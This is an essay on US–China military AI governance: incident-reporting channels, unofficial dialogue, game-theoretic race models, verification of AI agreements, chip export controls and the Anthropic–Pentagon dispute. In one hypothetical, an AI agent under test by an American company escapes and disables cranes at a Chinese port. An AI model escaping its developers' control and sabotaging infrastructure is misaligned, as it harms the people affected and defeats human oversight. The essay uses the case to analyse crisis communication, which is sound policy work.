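A US–China channel for AI incidents would need a threshold for sending alerts. Each side will stop paying attention if the threshold is so low that it receives a stream of trivial software faults, but if it is too high, officials will wait for certainty while the other side prepares to respond. The 1971 US–Soviet agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war offers a possible solution, since it requires immediate notice of an accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could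 create a risk of nuclear war. An AI channel could use a similar test, in which a government sends an alert if its system has done something the other could mistake for an attack. The two sides would not need to agree on what counts as AI or autonomy to use this test.

A US–China crisis channel needs staff on duty at all hours who can read a message in a language they understand, confirm that it is genuine, and reach the people who can order a response. Authentication is especially important for this channel because AI can imitate a familiar voice. Washington and Moscow use nuclear risk reduction centers, permanently staffed offices that exchange written notices in fixed formats. They extended this system to cyber incidents in 2013, and the United States used it in October 2016 to warn Russia about interference in the presidential election. The United States and China have no equivalent centers.

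A channel that depends on a minister can fail for political reasons. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense ministry declined a call from Lloyd Austin, then the US defense secretary. A duty officer with standing instructions to acknowledge every message would be less likely to refuse.

A useful first message about a military AI incident could give the time and place, what the system did, whether it is still doing it, and what its owner is doing to stop it. It could leave out the code, the model and the cause, because an enemy could exploit these details and the owner may not know the cause yet. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, which states adopted five months after the Chernobyl disaster, similarly requires states to report the time, location and nature of an accident. But it makes reporting voluntary for accidents with nuclear weapons,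 and an AI channel might well make the same exception for military systems.

Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, would postpone detailed requirements. At a discussion on October 6, he proposed "selective sharing," in which the governments would first share limited information about incidents of concern, some of it already public (China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026)). This would let officials practice sharing information before a crisis. However, each government could still withhold the incidents that embarrass it most, which are likely to include military ones.

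The side that receives the message should acknowledge it and say what it has observed. Each side might then keep its forces away from the affected area until the system stops. Technical staff could meet some weeks later to examine the cause, much as the American and Soviet navies reviewed incidents every year under the 1972 agreement.

| Question | Settled by early December 2026 | Open |
|---|---|---|
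| Trigger | "AI incidents" or "SI incidents" | How serious they must be; whether near misses and military systems count |
| Recipient | No office announced | Which ministry; whether it works around the clock |
| Disclosure | No published requirement | What the first message must contain |
| Follow-up | No published procedure | Replies, restraint by both sides, later review |

The channel would be well suited to a case in which an AI agent being tested by an American company escaped and disabled the cranes at a Chinese port. This would look to China like an American cyberattack. Washington could send a message admitting the accident, listing the internet addresses the agent was using and promising that the company would shut it down within an hour. Chinese engineers could immediately block the addresses and see whether the attack stopped. But Washington could send such a message quickly only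 if the company had reported the problem to the government.

The near-boarding of the Chinese ship in the spring of 2026 would have been harder to handle through an incident channel. Until American officials checked the intelligence behind the report, they believed the cargo was real and had no AI incident to announce. They called off the operation once they found the error, so under a strict reporting threshold they would have had nothing to report. If they had discovered the error after a violent boarding, the most urgent message would have been from one military to the other, and a channel between economic officials could have delayed it. An incident channel works only once someone realizes that software is at fault, so good checks inside each military remain the first safeguard.

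Chinese experts also want limits on what counts as a security matter. One, cited in the newsletter aisafetychina, supports incident reporting, crisis communication and early warning but warns against using "AI security" to justify restrictions on civilian models, cloud services and scientific exchange. Beijing could therefore resist a broad trigger that seemed likely to help justify new export controls.

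### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua's CISS began more than four years before the official ones. At an event held by Brookings (2025), Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining magnate whose Minderoo Foundation supports the talks, traced the idea to a conversation with a "very senior leader" in Washington in the late 2010s. Since 2019 the two teams have held 14 rounds, or about one every six months.

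The teams found early on that they could use the same word and mean different things. They decided that the American and Chinese experts would write separate, parallel glossaries so that each side could see exactly what the other meant (Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*). This was more realistic than negotiating a single definition of every term, but it only reveals disagreements. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) noted that the two sides had not finalized a joint glossary. The Chinese experts had begun to define "meaningful human control," while the American terms did not include the phrase.

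In the 2024 statement, both presidents accepted "human control" over nuclear decisions, but experts who had met for years had not agreed on what such control requires. This disagreement may not matter much for a nuclear launch, because both countries want their leader to decide. It would matter a great deal if they extended the principle to conventional weapons, as Sun suggests they might do for other strategic systems.

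Members of both delegations have also published policy proposals. *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* has an American contribution by Sisson, of Brookings, and a Chinese one by Xiao, a deputy director of CISS, who devotes part of hers to American export controls and investment restrictions. The Brookings article *Advancing human control of military AI* (September 2026) also presents an American and a Chinese perspective, on acceptable uses of AI in national security. Writing separately lets the participants be frank, but officials must then work out which recommendations both sides support.

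The CISS collection of June 2026 shows that the Chinese participants do not all agree either. Xiao wants the two countries to explore confidence-building measures for military AI and cyber stability. She worries that one government may mistake another's system failure for hostile intent. Sun is more cautious about military subjects and would deepen the existing agreement on principles before starting substantive military dialogue or technical cooperation. He would leave the definition of other strategic systems to Track 2 talks for now.

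Sun's order is politically easier, since both militaries are most secretive about their nuclear forces. But agreed principles do not specify what an officer should do when a drone hits a ship. The two militaries could start by applying Xiao's approach to peacetime encounters, where they already have rules and would not have to reveal anything about nuclear weapons.

### Is regular contact an achievement?

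Lonergan points out that the agreements of September 2026 have no means of enforcement or verification and do not restrain either country's AI. She therefore judges them as confidence-building measures. Even by that standard they are incomplete, because the two governments have not said how the channel they announced will work.

Some American experts hoped the talks would go further. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted AI safety agreements that would place some constraints on Chinese development and modest ones on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, did not expect arms control but thought the dialogue could define red lines on cyber operations and autonomous military escalation, among other subjects. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that both goals are too ambitious for the next phase. James Andrew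 Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, also rejects an arms-control approach for now. He said at the October discussion that the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data to negotiate arms control, and that standards and guidelines are more realistic.

Others see the contact itself as progress. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that working-level and military talks could make stability "more durable and institutionalized" than personal diplomacy between two leaders. Kelly and colleagues argue that Washington and Beijing need to make a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. Chan said approval from the top matters in China because it allows officials to engage at all.

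This argument is sound in principle, but official contact has so far been too infrequent to become a habit. The two governments held one session in May 2024 and another in September 2026, 28 months apart, and it is uncertain whether they held a third. Track 2 experts have met much more regularly, but they would not handle communication between the governments in a crisis.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace suggested two modest goals for November: turning the talks into a structured, continuing dialogue, and finding a way to communicate about AI incidents that cross borders. A continuing dialogue would need a calendar that both governments keep to even when relations are bad. Communication about incidents would need a named office on each side and a few test messages, and for military incidents it would also need officers from both armed forces, who have no announced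 role in the AI dialogue.

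## Why rivalry between major powers makes agreement hard

Chinese and American officials both warn about the dangers of military AI while their armed forces adopt it quickly. The warnings may still be sincere. A government can want common limits but refuse to adopt them first because it fears its rival would carry on and gain an advantage. This fear is hard to remove because software is difficult to inspect, civilian companies build much of it, acting faster is an advantage in war, and trade restrictions have made each government doubt the other's motives.

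### The incentive to race

A simple model quantifies the fear of going first. Two states each choose between restraint and racing. Restraint might mean testing a new targeting system for an extra year before fielding it, while racing means fielding it at once. The table gives each outcome's value to the state making the choice, on an arbitrary scale.

| Own choice | The other side shows restraint | The other side races |
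|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 4 | 0 |
| Racing | 3 or 5 | 2 |

Both states prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, which costs more and causes more accidents. Each does worst if it holds back while its rival races. Each state's best choice depends on how much it would gain by racing alone.

Suppose first that racing alone is worth 3 to a state, less than the 4 from mutual restraint, because a hastily built system may also harm its owner. Let *p* be the chance that the other side shows restraint. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is the better choice if *p* is above two-thirds. A state that puts the chance at 50% will race, although it would prefer that neither side did.

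In a trust dilemma, each side does best if both hold back, but will race if it expects the other to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence would be a trust dilemma, because even the winner would risk war or losing control of the system it built. In the paper's example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and mutual racing only 1. If a lone racer gets 2 and its rival 0, a state should hold back as long as it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too.

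If a state gets 5 from racing alone, the situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then one point better than restraint if the rival holds back and two points better if the rival races, so even a state that fully trusted its rival would race. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI race this way. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, weighted by the intensity of the rivalry, so a country that slows down for safety becomes less secure. But the formula has no term for accidents, so that conclusion is largely built into the definition.

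For military AI, the payoff from racing alone probably depends on the use. An error in one country's missile-warning software could kill people in both countries, so racing alone may be worth less than mutual restraint. A drone that recognizes tanks better than the enemy's drones gives its owner a clear advantage at less risk to itself, so a payoff of 5 is more realistic.

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement can work if each side can catch the other cheating. Suppose a state promises to hold back until it detects cheating and then to race. A rival that cheats gets 5 if it escapes detection and 2 if it is caught, because both sides then race. If the chance of detection is *d*, cheating is worth 5 − 3*d* on average. Restraint is worth 4, so inspectors would need only a one-in-three chance of detecting cheating to remove the gain from it.

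### What the model omits

The one-third figure depends on the victim being able to respond in time. If a cheat's head start still earns it 3 after detection, the chance of detection needed to deter it rises to one-half. If the cheat still earns more than 4, even certain detection will not deter it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) therefore treats the first defector's gain as a key test of an agreement's stability.

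*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how the time to respond to a violation could shrink during an agreement between two countries to pause work on the most advanced AI. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly resumed work would advance faster the longer the pause had lasted. The country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up with its paused rival at the start of the agreement, but less than six months two years later. In Gan's main example, cooperation can last about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, and doubling it makes cooperation impossible from the start. These numbers depend on assumed values and concern civilian laboratories. The problem may be worse for weapons, because an army could prepare a software update in secret and install it within days.

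False alarms also weaken an agreement. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest state 10% of the time, and both sides then race, the expected value of honesty falls to 3.8 and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises to 40%. False alarms are likely with military AI because a malfunction can look like a violation.

The model also has only two players with identical interests. An agreement between China and the United States would leave Russia free to race, and a country that is behind may value a pause differently from one that is ahead. *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (Qi, 2026) adds that both countries want to use AI to change the balance in their favor, not merely to defend the status quo. Qi, a scholar at Peking University, warns that they could "win the race but lose security."

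### Why inspectors cannot count software like missiles

Arms inspectors have mostly checked things they could see or measure. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, they had to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a detector that distinguished the two by the neutrons from their warheads. American and Soviet experts could check the reading against an objective standard.

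Fujimoto and Benz find no equivalent for AI. Researchers are trying to trace how neural networks produce their outputs, but their methods do not yet provide evidence that most experts would accept as conclusive.

Counting drones is not enough either, because a software update can remove the need for human approval. Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the approved software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and check later that it still matches, without reading the program. This could work for weapons in storage. But the inspectors would need to be sure that the drones run the file they checked, and they would learn nothing from the fingerprint about drones they had never seen.

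### Inspections that reveal too much

Full access would let inspectors learn much more, but it would also help their side plan an attack. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency–security trade-off. An agreement needs enough inspection to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement. If one side needs more inspection to be reassured than the other can safely allow, they cannot reach an agreement that would benefit both.

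In the race model, the chance of detection had to be at least one-third to deter cheating. Suppose a review of an army's test manuals would reveal a violation 10% of the time, and a search of its targeting records 50% of the time. If the army opens only the manuals, the inspection is too weak to deter cheating. But the army has good reason to keep the targeting records closed. They would show whether officers approved each strike, but also which sensors found the targets and how quickly the army can attack. A rival could use that information to decide what to jam and how often to move its launchers.

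In Coe and Vaynman's account, Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office responsible for his personal security. Saddam feared that inspections would help the United States overthrow him, and the CIA had in fact penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

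States can resist inspections to hide weaknesses as well as strengths. Britain resisted them between the world wars partly because they would have exposed what its navy minister called the "bareness of the cupboard." An army whose AI works badly would have a similar reason to keep inspectors out, because its enemies might fear it less if they knew.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspector could ease the trade-off by reporting only whether a state complies. Both sides would have to trust the inspector not to leak anything else, though, and the Iraqi case makes such trust harder. Better sensing from outside can also help, as satellites did in the Cold War, but a satellite photograph of a data center doesn't show what the software inside does.

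### Proposals for checking compliance

Most current proposals begin with computing hardware, because advanced chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make. States would gather chips in monitored data centers, and inspectors would check how the chips were used. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, four include monitoring mechanisms on the chips, and six include challenge inspections, in which one side can demand access to a site it suspects.

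The simplest verification methods are the closest to ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, although it takes a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, accept that many of the ideal technical tools do not exist yet but argue that more physical access can often replace them. This is a problem at military sites, because armed forces want to refuse physical access above all. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, adds that researchers have not examined many of the practical questions in detail.

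These proposals apply mainly to the largest AI models. An army can use far fewer chips to train software that recognizes tanks, then run it on a small computer inside a drone, so inspectors at large data centers could easily miss it.

Inspecting test procedures would suit military AI better. Qi thinks China and the United States might eventually share some testing practices. If an army demonstrated its methods on a neutral scenario, a rival's engineers could judge whether it takes testing seriously, but they would have to trust its claim that the weapons in the field had passed.

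| Proposal | What it could reveal | What it could miss | Risk to military secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centers | Large, undeclared training runs | Small models; hidden sites | Moderate, but high at military sites |
| Monitoring mechanisms on chips | What kind of work the chips do | Chips without the mechanism | Spying or a hidden off switch |
| Inspecting test procedures | Whether an army has sound methods | Whether fielded weapons passed | Low if real scenarios stay secret |
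| Inspecting targeting records | Whether people approved strikes | Forged or deleted records | Very high |

None of the four provides strong evidence about weapons in use while keeping the risk to secrets low. A review of test procedures is the most realistic first step, though it would do more to build familiarity than to deter cheating.

### Civilian technology with military uses

Almost every technology has some military use, but some are much harder to control than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines two features that affect this: how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses, and how deeply the technology is built into the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widespread.

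After the First World War, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and had no civilian equivalent, but not air forces, because a factory that made passenger planes could switch to bombers. AI is more like aircraft in this respect. For this reason, Katzke and Futerman, who are optimistic about an agreement on superintelligence, think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. They suggest separate agreements for narrower systems such as autonomous military drones.

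The best answer to the dual-use problem is to regulate AI at the point where it becomes distinctly military, such as the connection between targeting software and the release of a weapon. Hospitals and banks have no such connection, so the rule would not burden them. Inspectors would still need access to the weapons to check compliance.

Governments can also restrict who gets the technology. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the chips' computing power in other countries. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, restricts such rentals too. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China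 or certain other countries. The threshold is roughly the computing power of 760 Nvidia H100 chips, a model from 2022. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a license. The rule also requires licenses for many sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass the chips on.

The rule classifies customers by nationality rather than by what they do. A Chinese company that designs medicines would face the same requirement as one that designs missiles. This is crude but understandable, since a data center may not know what its customers' models are for, and a model can be put to a different use after training. But it means a measure justified on military grounds restricts a large part of China's civilian economy.

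### Disputes between AI companies and the Pentagon

Fujimoto and Benz point out that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies are leading that of AI. Those companies may want limits that their own government rejects. Anthropic, an American AI company, allowed the Pentagon to use its model Claude in war, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human involvement. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026) reports that the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit every lawful use. A $200 million contract collapsed, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk.

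Courts have reached different conclusions about the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic. In August 2026 federal judge Rita Lin called them "illegal and baseless" (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). Under her ruling, the Pentagon may stop buying Claude but may not use its other powers to punish the company for refusing its terms (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). Anthropic had also brought a narrower case in Washington (Fortune, *Judge*, 2026). On September 25 an appeals court there upheld the blacklisting (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026), with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

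The Pentagon might still accept a limit in a treaty with a rival after rejecting the same limit from its own supplier. It may object mainly to letting a company decide how the armed forces fight, and a treaty would leave that decision to governments. The dispute is stronger evidence that company policies cannot replace international rules than that the Pentagon would reject such a treaty. An armed force can change suppliers, and a rival has no right to check how it uses the product.

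### War rewards speed

AI has greatly shortened the time between finding a target and striking it, according to Feng, and armed forces have built large language models into their command systems. An army at war wants this speed because targets move. Suppose an enemy missile launcher stays in place for ten minutes after firing. An army that needs 12 minutes to find, identify and strike it will always be too late. If AI cuts the time to six minutes, the army can use three more for a human check and still hit the launcher. The enemy then learns to move after seven minutes, which leaves one minute for the check. Competition has removed most of the human control, even though neither side decided to give it up.

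War also changes what governments will accept. The countries bordering Russia that left the landmine treaty had joined it when an invasion seemed less likely. A state that expects to fight soon will give more weight to the next battle than to the long-term benefits of common rules.

However, the pressure to act quickly varies by target. At the American pace of about 340 targets a day in the Iran war, an extra half hour of checking for each would take 170 hours a day, or 22 people working eight-hour shifts. That is a small number for a system with more than 100,000 users, although the checkers would need the right training and independent information. The school in Minab could not move, so checking whether the information about it was still current would have sacrificed little or no military advantage.

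States could therefore agree on stricter checks for fixed targets and leave more freedom for urgent ones, such as incoming missiles. This would cover many cases in which speed is convenient but not necessary, though it would not protect civilians near a moving launcher.

### Export controls and distrust

The November chip rule also affected relations between the two governments that would have to agree on limits. China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted and said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

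The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, described the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions. BIS (2026) also said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. In the AI dialogue, Chinese negotiators will discuss safety with Bessent, whose department has just restricted their country's access to AI. They may suspect that a proposed safety rule is also meant to restrict that access.

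American policy has also been hard to predict. In January 2026 the government eased its licensing policy on some chips, including Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*). Ten months later it tightened the rules on remote access, and members of Congress want to go further. One proposal would let Congress review licenses for chip sales to China (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). Beijing therefore has reason to doubt that a concession from one part of the American government would last.

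Export controls may also make verification harder. Feng writes that China is responding with its own chips and AI models adapted to them, so the two countries are forming parallel technology ecosystems. A monitoring mechanism on American chips would not cover Chinese ones. China could also suspect that an American mechanism contained a hidden switch, as Pakistan did when the United States considered sharing its nuclear locks.

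Supporters of the controls can reply that they slow the PLA's access to the best AI, and that the United States could offer to relax them in exchange for limits. It has not publicly offered this. The rule also did not stop the two leaders from meeting in Shenzhen on the day it took effect. The Tsinghua scholar Sun Chenghao has said that tension between the two countries makes cooperation on AI governance "logically difficult," but he also sees military AI as possible common ground (Chen and Chen, in *Chinese and US experts agree*). His colleague Xiao Qian was more pessimistic, saying at a Beijing forum in 2025 that even the smallest consensus was extremely challenging (Xinhua (2025)). The controls have not ended the talks, but they make it harder for either side to believe that the other's safety proposals are only about safety.

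### What past agreements between enemies required

Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because China and Russia want to overturn the order that the United States calls stable. In May 2026, the Chinese general Meng Xiangqing made a similar accusation in the other direction, criticizing countries that seek "absolute strategic superiority." He also said that China would support a binding agreement on military AI "when conditions are ripe" (Jiang 2026, *Major powers urged to guard strategic stability*).

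Enemies have often limited their weapons despite disagreeing about the world. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I, their first agreement on strategic arms, in 1972 and the INF Treaty in 1987, while aiming nuclear missiles at each other. An analysis in War on the Rocks, an American security magazine, finds that arms control is possible in tense times as well as calmer ones. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) explains that successful agreements served several purposes at once, so people who wanted disarmament, stability or an advantage over the other side could all support the same text.

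Still, such agreements are rare, and Coe and Vaynman show that they depended on particular conditions. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964. SALT I succeeded a few years later because satellites had improved enough for each side to count the other's missiles without inspectors. For the INF Treaty, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere," then realized it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The two sides settled on narrower inspections, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

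| Condition | Past example | Military AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Each side can see violations for itself | Satellites counted missile silos | Missing for software; partly present when ships or drones meet |
| The victim has time to respond | A battleship took years to build | Often missing, because software updates are fast |
| Limited inspections are informative | The INF sensor identified banned missiles | No accepted equivalent |
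| Both governments want limits | Washington and Moscow signed the INF Treaty | They want talks, but have not agreed on limits |

The last condition is political. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that two rivals must be open to a deal before technical questions matter, and this openness seems to be missing. Acton, McDonald and Vaddi found that the Chinese, Russian and American governments say they support arms control but disagree deeply about its purposes and preconditions. Existing limits have also weakened. New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

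Political conditions can change faster than technical ones, though. The Soviet Union had long refused inspections on its territory. In the mid-1980s its leaders concluded that their military was resisting mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and that inspectors would do little damage to Soviet power. Some of the secrets armed forces now keep about their AI may be equally harmless to share, but a government would have to question its own military to find out which.
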